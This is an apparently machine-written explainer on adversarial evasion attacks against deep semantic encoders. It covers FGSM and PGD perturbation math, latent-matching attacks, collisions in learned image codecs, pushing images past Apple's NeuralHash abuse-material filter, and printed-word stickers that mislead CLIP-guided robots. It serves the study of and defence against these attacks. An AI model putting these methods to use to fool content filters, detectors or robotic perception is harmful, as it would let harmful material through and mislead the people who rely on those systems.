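# Adversarial evasion attacks on deep semantic encoders

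## How a deep encoder passes meaning to a receiver

A deep semantic encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a laser scan of a street, into a compact list of numbers meant to keep what matters about its content. A second system, the receiver, uses only these numbers to rebuild the picture, describe it in words or pick a steering command. In an adversarial evasion attack, someone makes a calculated change to the input or the numbers, too small to notice, so that the receiver produces an output with a different meaning. Researchers first described the problem in image classifiers in 2013 and have since looked for it in other systems that use encoders, including image compression, experimental radio links, language models that accept pictures, and cars.

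The same notation applies to all of these. Let x be the input, f the encoder, and z = f(x) the code, which the literature also calls the latent representation. Let g be the receiver, so that g(f(x)) is its output when there is no attack. The attacker adds a perturbation d either before the encoder, which gives g(f(x + d)), or after it, which gives g(f(x) + d). The perturbation has one entry per pixel value when it is added to an image, but only one per number in the code when it is added to the code.

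Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*, built a small system that sends images of handwritten digits. Each input is a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, represented by 784 numbers. The encoder passes these through a layer of 196 units and outputs a code of 25 to 100 numbers. The transmitter sends each number in the code as one radio symbol, and the channel adds random noise. The decoder rebuilds a 784-pixel image from the noisy symbols, and a separate classifier identifies the digit in it.

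The system includes a classifier because a rebuilt image can look like the original and still lose its meaning. Engineers usually train an encoder and decoder to minimise reconstruction error, often the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Sagduyu and colleagues give the example of a car that sends another car a picture of a traffic sign. The picture may arrive with a small reconstruction loss, but if the second car cannot recognise the sign, a semantic error has occurred. They therefore train the system to minimise the MSE plus a penalty, weighted at 0.2, for any amount by which the classifier's loss exceeds a set threshold.

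In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) distinguished three levels of communication problems. The technical level concerns how accurately a system transmits symbols, the semantic level concerns how precisely those symbols convey the desired meaning, and a third level concerns whether the message has the desired effect on conduct. Claude Shannon's mathematics, which Weaver was explaining to a wider audience, dealt with the technical level, and communications engineering largely stayed there for decades. An evasion attack on a semantic encoder targets the semantic level, so the symbols may arrive almost unchanged but convey a different meaning.

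### Four arrangements of encoder and receiver

The simplest case is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to make g(f(x)) close to x even though z is much smaller. A learned image codec, the neural counterpart of JPEG, also rounds z to whole numbers and packs these into bits without further loss. Its training minimises R + λD, where R is the number of bits, D is the reconstruction error and λ sets the weight given to that error. Here g outputs an image, and it is often a person who interprets it.

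A semantic radio link has to get the code through a noisy channel as well. In a conventional link, one module compresses the data, another adds redundancy for error correction, and engineers design the two separately, as Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, set out. The aim is to recover every bit, whatever the bits are about. Deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), which Eirina Bourtsoulatze, David Burth Kurka and Deniz Gündüz introduced for images in 2019, replaces both modules with one trained pair. The encoder maps pixels directly to the values that the transmitter sends, with no bits in between, and the decoder maps the received values directly to pixels. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, write the received signal as

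r = |h|z + w

where h describes how the channel weakens the signal and w is random noise; the receiver outputs g(r). Training runs through this simulated channel, so the decoder learns from noisy codes from the start. Whether that makes it sturdier or more fragile under attack is a matter of dispute.

DeepSC, which Huiqiang Xie and colleagues published in 2021, does the same job for text. A semantic encoder built on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, turns a sentence into vectors, and a smaller channel encoder prepares them for radio transmission. The receiver reverses both steps and produces a sentence word by word. Xie and colleagues judged the system partly by how close the decoded sentence was in meaning to the original, so a paraphrase could count as a success even if its bits didn't match.

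In a vision-language model, a vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and outputs a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the user's question as input and writes an answer. Here g is the language model, and g(f(x)) is text. There is no radio channel and usually no image decoder. A changed code can lead to a wrong description of the image, or to an action if the model controls software or a machine.

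Vehicles can also share what their sensors pick up, a practice called collaborative perception. A car at a junction cannot see through a parked lorry, but another car on the far side may have a clear view. Sending raw camera or laser data takes a lot of bandwidth, so each car encodes its data into a feature map, a grid of vectors laid out over the surroundings, and sends that. The receiving car fuses the incoming maps with its own and runs an object detector on the result. This arrangement raises a security concern that the others don't, because several encoders feed one receiver and some of them belong to strangers.

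### Semantic communication in 6G standards

Both ends of a semantic link need matching neural networks, so its use outside the laboratory depends heavily on standards. For mobile networks, these come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecommunications standards bodies. For 6G, its current cycle, Release 20, contains only studies, and the first specifications will follow in Release 21 (Jain and Chen, *3GPP Release 20*, April 2026).

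Zhang and colleagues report that 3GPP's first 6G report, TR 22.870, formally includes two semantic communication use cases. One is *AI-driven multi-vehicle cooperative perception*, which *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) lists as a semantic communication proposal accepted at a meeting of 3GPP's service requirements group. In the June 2025 draft of TR 22.870, 3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025), a car with a blocked view asks the network for help. The base station picks suitable cars nearby, which encode their sensor data into "semantic features" such as the size, position and velocity of objects. The first car decodes these features and fuses them into a complete map. The base station is also supposed to verify the shared data to prevent malicious attacks, but the draft gives no method for this.

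The second use case is harder to identify, because no use-case title in the June 2025 draft contains the words "semantic communication". It may have been added later, since the AI chapter grew from 39 use cases in that draft to 61 in the count that Jain and Chen presented. A use case describes what a future network might be good for, but only the requirements that 3GPP draws from it bind later work. In the draft, the vehicle use case led to a single potential requirement, that the network should provide efficient mechanisms for devices to collaborate, with no mention of semantic coding. The consolidated AI requirements in 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026) do not mention semantic communication either. Judging by the clause numbers, the vehicle use case is one of several sources there for a general requirement on coordinating groups of AI applications. 3GPP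 approved the full report in March 2026, and TelecomTV's *3GPP* (2026) puts its length at over 590 pages.

The radio side is even more conventional. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, 3GPP had agreed, with conditions, to support a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which belongs to a classical family of error-correcting codes that 5G already uses. Semantic compression appeared only in one contributor's proposal for channel feedback, the reports that a phone sends about radio conditions. 3GPP does not standardise the AI models themselves. An industry panel at the Next G Alliance's *Technology Roadmap Working Group* likewise expected semantic methods to begin with channel feedback and machine-to-machine traffic, and to reach human-centred uses later. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is preparing its own reports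 on the subject, but the one on connected devices and smart cities was still a draft in early 2026 (ITU, 2026). An image link that runs on DeepJSCC is therefore a research design for now, and attacks on it target prototypes and simulations, whereas vision-language models are already in everyday use.

### What sets evasion apart

Evasion happens while the system is in use. The attacker exploits mistakes that the trained model already makes, without changing the training data or the weights of f and g. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training data or the training process.

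A backdoor attack needs access at both training and test time. Sagduyu and colleagues describe one in which the attacker adds a nine-pixel plus sign to the corner of some training images and changes their labels, for instance from 4 to 9. Later, the attacker adds the same plus sign to a new image to trigger the error. The plus sign would not have this effect on a model trained on clean data. An evasion attacker does not alter the training data, and so has to search for a perturbation that works on the model as it stands.

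Evasion is harder to distinguish from jamming. An ordinary jammer transmits noise to drown out a signal and needs to know little about how the receiver decodes it. An evasion attacker on a radio link may also transmit an unwanted signal, d, so that the receiver works from r + d. But the attacker calculates which direction of d most changes the output of g, rather than choosing d at random. Meng and colleagues accordingly list semantic adversarial attacks and semantic jamming as separate threats to the transmission stage, and poisoning of a system's knowledge base as a threat to training.

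How well an attacker can make that calculation depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker has to query the system and study its outputs, or compute d on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also observe the received signal and tailor d to each transmission. They present this as a worst case, and it is, because in practice an attacker's transmitter would have to read the signal and add to it at almost the same moment.

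An untargeted attack succeeds if the receiver gets any wrong meaning, for example if it fails to recognise a stop sign. A targeted attack is generally harder, because it succeeds only if the receiver gets the meaning the attacker chose, for example if it mistakes the stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

The perturbation budget limits the size of d. For images, it is usually a cap ε on the change to any single pixel value, written ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε. For radio signals, a cap on total energy, ‖d‖² ≤ ρ, is more natural because a transmitter has limited power. One can measure how much damage an attacker can do within the budget or, as Zhang and colleagues do, find the smallest average power ρ* the attacker needs to raise the distortion to a given level D*. A more robust system has a higher ρ*.

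### Computing the perturbation

Training a neural network means measuring its error with a loss function, calculating how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. A gradient attack uses the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input in the direction that increases the loss.

Take a learned image codec and an attacker who wants to spoil the picture. Let the loss be

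L(d) = ‖g(f(x + d)) − x‖²

the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the true one. The gradient ∇L(d) is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. Software computes the list by working backwards through g and then through f.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

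d = ε · sign(∇L(0))

The attacker determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, then moves every value in the harmful direction by the full amount allowed. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (0.3, −0.02, 1.1) and the cap is 4 brightness levels. Then d = (4, −4, 4). The second value hardly affects the loss, but it moves as far as the others because the cap applies to each pixel separately, so moving one less would not allow another to move more. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible attack within the cap. Under an energy cap, the best step is instead the gradient scaled to the permitted length, which puts most of the energy into the pixels that affect the loss most.

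Real encoders and decoders curve, and a direction that looks harmful at x may stop being harmful a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard test of robustness in 2017, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

dₖ₊₁ = Π( dₖ + α · sign(∇L(dₖ)) )

Here k counts the steps, α is the step size, which is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which brings d back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For a per-pixel cap, the projection clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. The attacker also keeps x + d within the valid range of brightness. The method is called descent even though the attacker climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget rather than from zero, and attackers often repeat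 it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. A run of N steps takes roughly N times as much computation as FGSM and usually finds stronger perturbations.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces x in the loss with the image they want the receiver to rebuild, and minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it. Against a vision-language model, the loss can measure how unlikely the model is to answer with the sentence the attacker wants. A latent-matching attack's loss measures only the distance between the code f(x + d) and the code of some other input, so the attacker needs the weights of f but not those of the receiver g.

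## What counts as imperceptible and what counts as a changed meaning

An evasion attack on a semantic encoder succeeds when three things are true. A person reads the altered input x + d as they read x. The receiver decodes a different meaning from it. And random noise of the same size as d does not have that effect. If H(x) is what a person reads in the input and M(x) is the meaning of the output g(f(x)), then

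H(x + d) = H(x),

M(x + d) ≠ M(x), and

M(x + n) = M(x) for nearly all random n with ‖n‖ = ‖d‖.

For short, these are the reading condition, the meaning condition and the noise condition.

Without the reading condition, replacing a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign would count as an attack, even though the receiver would be right to decode a speed limit. Without the meaning condition, any shift in the code would count, including the slight one caused by resaving a photograph as a JPEG. Without the noise condition, an encoder that breaks down on any grainy picture would count as attacked, when it is just unreliable. Testing the noise condition takes many random patterns of the right size, since a single harmless one proves little.

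The reading condition has a weak and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. In the weak version, people still see the same content, though they may notice that something is off. In the strong version, they can't tell that anything has changed. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a test of the weak version, in which 349 people looked at altered handwritten digits. At distortions below 14.29%, they recognised 95% of the samples as digits and named 90% correctly, but the results don't show whether they noticed the alterations. The ten-label reading test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button because a lucky guess would otherwise count as recognition.

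The definition here requires only the weak version. An attack that also meets the strong one is imperceptible.

### How small a change has to be

Most papers cap the change to each pixel instead of asking people to judge the images. They state the cap on different scales, which can hide large differences. A cap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.05 × 255 = 12.75 grey levels, about 60% more than the common cap of 8.

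Even a change of 8/255 may be too large to count as imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each, one at a time, and asked whether each photograph was perturbed. The participants had seen examples beforehand, so they knew what to look for. They almost always missed the smallest changes but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

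Other experiments give very different figures for the same cap. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were perturbed flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports 60.8% correct answers at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255 for pairs of face photographs.

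This is partly because attacks use the same perturbation budget differently. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw 40 images, each perturbed at 16/255 by one of four methods. The experimenters told them, falsely, that half were clean and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from each of two others.

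How visible a change is also depends on the image. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the same change is easier to see on a flat area, such as a clear sky, than on a textured one, and easier to see in red and green than in blue. It therefore uses a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates the smallest change a person could see at each pixel. The limit also depends on the medium. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine reading of votes, treats changes under 8/255 as unnoticeable in digital images but allows 16/255 in physical ones. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six election-security experts chose the same 16/255 by majority vote after looking at physical examples.

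Image-quality metrics are another substitute for human judgement. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels for 8-bit images. If an attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε, as FGSM does, the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/ε). This is 42.1 dB for ε = 2, 30.1 dB for ε = 8 and 24.0 dB for ε = 16.

Authors disagree about the PSNR below which a change becomes visible. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* puts the limit at 40 dB, and *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* puts it at 30 dB. A full-strength change of 8 levels therefore counts as invisible only under the 30 dB limit. PSNR is also an average, so it can hide large local changes. The perturbations in the 3D Gaussian Splatting paper pass at 36.7 dB, although the largest change to any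 one value averages 0.187 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 48 grey levels.

Two newer metrics are designed to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images and equals 0 when the features match. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack at 8/255, compared with 0.006 for re-saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. Some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection, and the paper does not claim that the attack is invisible.

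*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, has a mean SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. Both are well below the 0.985 that *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* pairs with its 40 dB limit. *RAID* also warns that low measured distortion on such metrics doesn't prove that people can't see the change. Pixel distances have the same problem. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people each picked the five images closest to a source image. On average, two people's choices differed by less than one image, but a person's choices differed by more than one image from the ranking based on summed pixel differences.

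On a radio link, an attacker who adds d after the encoder leaves the sender's picture unchanged, so the reading condition holds automatically. The attacker instead has to keep the receiver from detecting d, which channel noise can mask. If d has a tenth of the noise power, the total unwanted power rises by 10%, or about 0.4 dB, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation in the channel. The natural measure is therefore the ratio of perturbation power to noise power.

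Some systems also run a detector, which computes a suspicion score for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers have to set the threshold high enough that clean inputs rarely trigger it, so some perturbed inputs can also score below it. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss and look for a perturbation that stays below the threshold. A person may still notice this perturbation, and the detector may flag others that no person could see.

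### Why text has no invisible step

A pixel can change by a single grey level, but the smallest edit to a sentence replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character, which a reader can see. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the number of characters an attacker may edit. The paper tests attacks on the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. When the attacker may edit one character, a standard CLIP model sorts only 44.5% of news items into the right topic.

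Changing one character can also change a sentence's meaning. If "a photo of a cat" becomes "a photo of a car", an image generator is right to draw a car. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work that found such word swaps in practice, and in training they adopt its rule that an edit must not create a new English word. They don't apply the rule in the news test, so some of the errors there may come from sentences whose meaning had changed.

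Replacing whole words with similar ones is no safer for preserving meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a team that found its own word-level attacks had changed the meaning in 56.5% of cases, which violates the reading condition. The least visible edit replaces a character with a look-alike, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а". The two look the same on screen but have different character codes. Software can undo the substitution by converting look-alikes to one standard form before encoding.

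### Whether small perturbations also sway people

The reading condition assumes that a perturbation computed against a network has little effect on human judgement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gave early evidence of some effect. When people saw an image only briefly and had to choose between two wrong labels, they tended to choose the attacker's.

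Over the next few years, researchers disagreed about how much humans and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict how a machine will label such images, even ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that much of this agreement comes from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With tighter control over the images and the answer options, agreement fell to near chance. But many of these images looked odd, so neither result settles what a subtle change to an ordinary photograph does.

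Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested that directly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a photograph and chose between its true class, such as dog, and the attacker's target class, such as cat. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 levels, which is a large cap. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and statistics but largely destroys its effect on networks. People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the flipped one, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A flipped perturbation also tests the noise condition more strictly than random noise does, because it has the same texture as the attack.

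Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, capped the perturbation at 2 to 16 levels and gave unlimited time. Participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might see two omelettes, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and have to say which looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, their choices followed the attack about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the omelette experiment, with a cap of 2 levels, people followed the attack on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbation followed it on 85.3%. The effect on people is therefore real but very small, and it showed up only because the two pictures had the same obvious content. When participants had to name single images, they made few mistakes even at 16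 levels, so the reading condition held.

Small perturbations can change the category people see in an image if they are computed against a robust network, one that has gone through adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people an image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. Perturbations computed against an ordinary network hardly affected the answers. Those computed against a robust network, at the largest budget in the main tests, moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

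Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because their total length ‖d‖ is at most 30, well below the usual distance between two natural photographs. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 30 spread over the image's 150,528 values is a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels, more than twice the common cap of 8. The result is therefore not evidence that attacks at 8/255 change what people see, but it does mean that measuring a perturbation's size is no substitute for asking people what they see, especially when the target is a robust encoder.

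### Four tests for a changed meaning

The simplest test for changed meaning is to run a classifier on the receiver's output and check whether the label changes. But the classifier is a neural network with its own weaknesses, so an attacker may fool it while the reconstructed image still looks right to a person. The test then counts a semantic error where a person would see none.

For text, engineers often measure word overlap. The best-known measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It combines the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also appear in a reference. Suppose the sender's sentence is "the road ahead is clear" and the receiver decodes "the road ahead is closed". The shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and their geometric mean gives a BLEU score of 0.67. The paraphrase "no obstacles in front" is harmless but shares no words with the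 original, so it scores 0, far below the dangerous error.

Many studies now use a language model as the judge because it can recognise a paraphrase. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to judge whether captions fitted their images and whether answers to questions about the images were correct. For the questions, they gave GPT-4 the tested model's answer and a reference answer. A judge that relies on a reference can mark down a correct answer for including a true detail that the reference leaves out. Captions for unaltered images scored only 70 to 79%, so a score of 70% does not by itself indicate an attack.

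The last test measures what the receiving system does. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed stickers in a simulated home and checked whether a robot picked up the wrong object. This outcome matters to users, but the test works only if the robot can do the task without an attack. Of the 1,199 available tasks, the unattacked robot completed 10 and failed only at the last step in another 49. The authors could use only those 59, because in the rest they couldn't have told the attack's effect from ordinary failure.

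Comparing actions can also miss a change of meaning. If a car's vision system misclassifies a stop sign as a pedestrian, the car will still brake, so the action test detects no error. The same misclassification could matter a great deal a moment later, when the car has to either keep waiting or move off.

### Whose meaning counts

All four tests need a reference, which could come from the sender, the receiving machine or a human observer. Weaver used the sender's intention, which is the natural choice for an ordinary message. This does not work when the sender is the attacker, for example when someone alters a forbidden picture to get it past a filter.

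The machine's own output for the clean input is easy to record but may be wrong. If a receiver misreads a clean stop sign as a speed limit and a perturbation corrects the error, the output has changed, but this is not a successful attack. Training a network to resist small perturbations also does not make its judgements match people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, for example a lion to one and a race car to the other. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched an individual person's choice 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

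The classifiers' average agreement with people has to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each trial always prefer opposite labels and exactly one of them agrees with the person. The figures near 50% therefore show only that none of the four classifiers was noticeably closer to people than the others. A better comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

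For pictures and text, the sensible reference is what people see or read in the clean input, and an attack should count only if the receiver interpreted that input correctly before the attack. Where no person sees the input, as with laser scans shared between cars, the reference has to be what was on the road. People don't always agree, so a test on ambiguous pictures should report how often they agree.

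### Collisions, stickers and wrinkles

Some attacks meet the definition only in part. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) alter a source picture until a learned codec compresses it to exactly the same bits as a quite different target picture. Rounding and packing into bits are hard to differentiate through, so they leave out those steps and run a white-box latent-matching attack on the unrounded code. Ordinary gradient descent either got stuck or turned the source into the target. The attack worked when they changed only every third row of pixels and stopped as soon as the bits matched.

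Against two versions of a simple codec, the attack succeeded every time at the three lowest quality settings. At the fourth setting, it succeeded on 32% of face images and more than 90% of images from two other collections. It never succeeded at the fifth setting or above. Against a more elaborate codec, it succeeded in 4 to 33% of attempts at the two lowest settings and never at higher ones. JPEG produced no collisions. The low settings matter because these codecs compressed images more tightly than JPEG only at those settings.

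The meaning condition is fully met here, because a decoder given identical bits rebuilds the identical picture. Anyone who digitally signs the compressed file has in effect signed both images. Random noise would almost never produce an exact match with a chosen file. But the altered pictures are visibly noisy, with a multi-scale SSIM similarity to the source of only about 0.7, so the attack is not imperceptible. It still succeeds, because people can recognise the source.

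As a defence, Madden and colleagues also propose storing some of the codec's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This cut the attack's success rate to zero for all three codecs at the lowest quality setting. However, they tested it only against the same attack, which they already knew failed under reduced precision. An attack designed for the lower precision might do better.

Perceptual hashing has a similar weakness. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits meant to stay the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so that a service can recognise known images. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a perceptual hashing system for finding child sexual abuse material. Its encoder turns a picture into a point with 128 coordinates, and each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a dividing plane the point is on. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break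 Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and used its gradients to push harmless pictures across the planes. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked the nearest hash in a stand-in database of dog pictures and matched it exactly in 90.81% of cases. The mean SSIM was 0.96, though some images had visible patches of colour. An attacker could use the method to make an innocent person's photographs trigger the filter.

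Struppek and colleagues also altered pictures to change their hashes so that the filter would miss them. They changed at least one bit of every picture's hash, in about five gradient steps on average. But ordinary editing also changes the hash. Rotating a picture by one degree changes more than 5% of the bits, and mirroring it changes 29%. A changed hash is therefore weak evidence of an evasion attack, much weaker than a match with a chosen hash.

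Readable text in a scene can fool an encoder without the attacker computing any gradients. Iranmanesh and Liu printed the name of the object a robot was looking for on a sticker and put it on the robot's route. CLIP encodes a picture of a word similarly to the object the word names, and the sticker scored about as high as the real object. The robot picked the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks. In 37 of those it picked up the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife with a sticker behind it.

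Anyone in the room can read the sticker and still knows that it isn't a cup, so the reading condition holds only in its weak version. The fair control would be a sticker of the same size with an unrelated word. That sticker probably wouldn't work as an attack, since other objects scored clearly below the robot's threshold. The result also depends on the CLIP stage, which Iranmanesh and Liu added to represent newer systems. The original robot used a detector that ignores printed words. They confirmed the weakness in a separate CLIP-based robot that only navigates.

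Hu and colleagues warp a picture as if it were printed on creased cloth, adjust the brightness to match, and search for the most damaging creases, with up to 350 trials per image. On 300 photographs, the accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 97% to 43%. In a version labelled "random", it fell to 52%. If that means creases without a search, as the name suggests, then wrinkling alone accounts for 45 of the 54 points lost, and the search for only 9. The other three models show the same pattern. Most of the damage would then come from a general weakness to distorted pictures, which a crumpled poster could expose without an attacker.

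It is also unclear how natural the wrinkles look to people, because Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the images instead. For the same model, GPT-4o's average rating fell from 3.65 for the clean images to 2.29 for those with the most harmful wrinkles.

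## How a small perturbation moves the encoded representation

To make a receiver decode a particular wrong meaning, an attacker can take an input that already has this meaning and copy its code. Let xₜ be this target input and zₜ = f(xₜ) its code. In a latent-matching attack, the attacker has to

minimise ‖f(x + d) − zₜ‖², subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

Suppose x is a photograph of a stop sign and xₜ is one of a speed-limit sign. The attacker encodes xₜ once, then uses PGD to alter the stop-sign photograph so that its code moves closer to the code of xₜ. If the two codes are close, the receiver gets almost the same numbers as if the sender had photographed a speed-limit sign. How close they need to be depends on how much the receiver magnifies small differences in the code, and the receiver's Lipschitz constant limits that magnification.

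The attacker never has to run g, so each step takes little computation, and the same perturbation can work against different receivers that use the same encoder.

Some researchers use a penalty instead of a hard cap and minimise λ‖d‖² + ‖f(x + d) − zₜ‖². A large λ keeps the perturbation small but gives a worse match to zₜ. The penalty sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so some images may change much more visibly than others.

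The untargeted version maximises ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖², the squared distance from the original code. A latent-matching attack is finished when its distance reaches zero, but the distance from the original code can keep growing for as long as the attacker can make d larger, so the search has no natural stopping point. A hard cap on d keeps the search finite, but the attacker still can't tell from the distance when the meaning has changed. The code may have moved a long way in a direction that only affects the background, or to a place where the decoder produces rubbish, so the attacker has to check the receiver's output separately. The search starts from a small random perturbation because the distance is at its minimum at d = 0 and the gradient there is zero.

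### How small changes add up

For a small enough d, the encoder behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Jd

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each number in the code and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which its row's number changes as its column's pixel value increases.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and one coordinate of its code is a weighted sum of them, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 grey levels. If every change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the coordinate, for a total of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so the coordinate moves by about √10,000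 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

Suppose stop signs have a value of 0 on this coordinate and speed-limit signs a value of 1.0. With random noise, the code ends up around 0.01 or −0.01, and the decoder still draws a stop sign. The noise would have to shift the code fifty times as far as it typically does to get it halfway to 1.0, which in practice never happens. When the signs of the pixel changes are aligned, the attacker gets halfway by changing each pixel by 0.005, and a smooth decoder would then draw something between the two traffic signs. At the full 0.01 per pixel, the code reaches 1.0 and the decoder draws a speed-limit sign. A person looking at the input would find it very hard to tell the aligned pattern from the random one.

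The perturbation in this example has a total length ‖d‖ of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 and moves the code by 1, so the encoder doesn't magnify it. The encoder adds up small changes across 10,000 pixels into a single number. This effect grows with image size. With four times as many pixels and weights half as large, the aligned pattern moves the code by 2.0, while random noise still moves it by 0.01.

A real code has many coordinates, and its Jacobian stretches some directions much more than others. The largest stretch, the maximum of ‖Jd‖/‖d‖, is the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ₁. Random noise gets a much smaller stretch, typically

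√((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)/N),

where k is the number of coordinates in the code and N is the number of pixel values. A code of 50 numbers can respond to at most 50 independent directions, so nearly all of a random pattern spread over 10,000 pixels is wasted.

An untargeted attacker with a limited energy budget can put all of it into the direction that the encoder stretches most. A latent-matching attacker has to move the code by exactly zₜ − f(x), and part of this movement may lie in directions that the encoder hardly stretches. Moving the code by a distance c in a direction with singular value σ takes a perturbation of length c/σ, which is large when σ is small. This is one reason why spoiling an output is easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

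Small singular values can also make an encoder look more robust than it is, because they weaken the gradients that attacks such as PGD follow. Gradients pass backwards through the same Jacobian, so directions with singular values near zero contribute almost nothing to them. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) identifies this as one reason standard attacks on autoencoders miss stronger perturbations, and proposes a method called GRILL to counteract it.

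### Matching the internal layers of classifiers

Latent matching also works on encoders that are designed by hand rather than trained, such as SIFT, a method for describing images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues showing that adversarial noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT representations.

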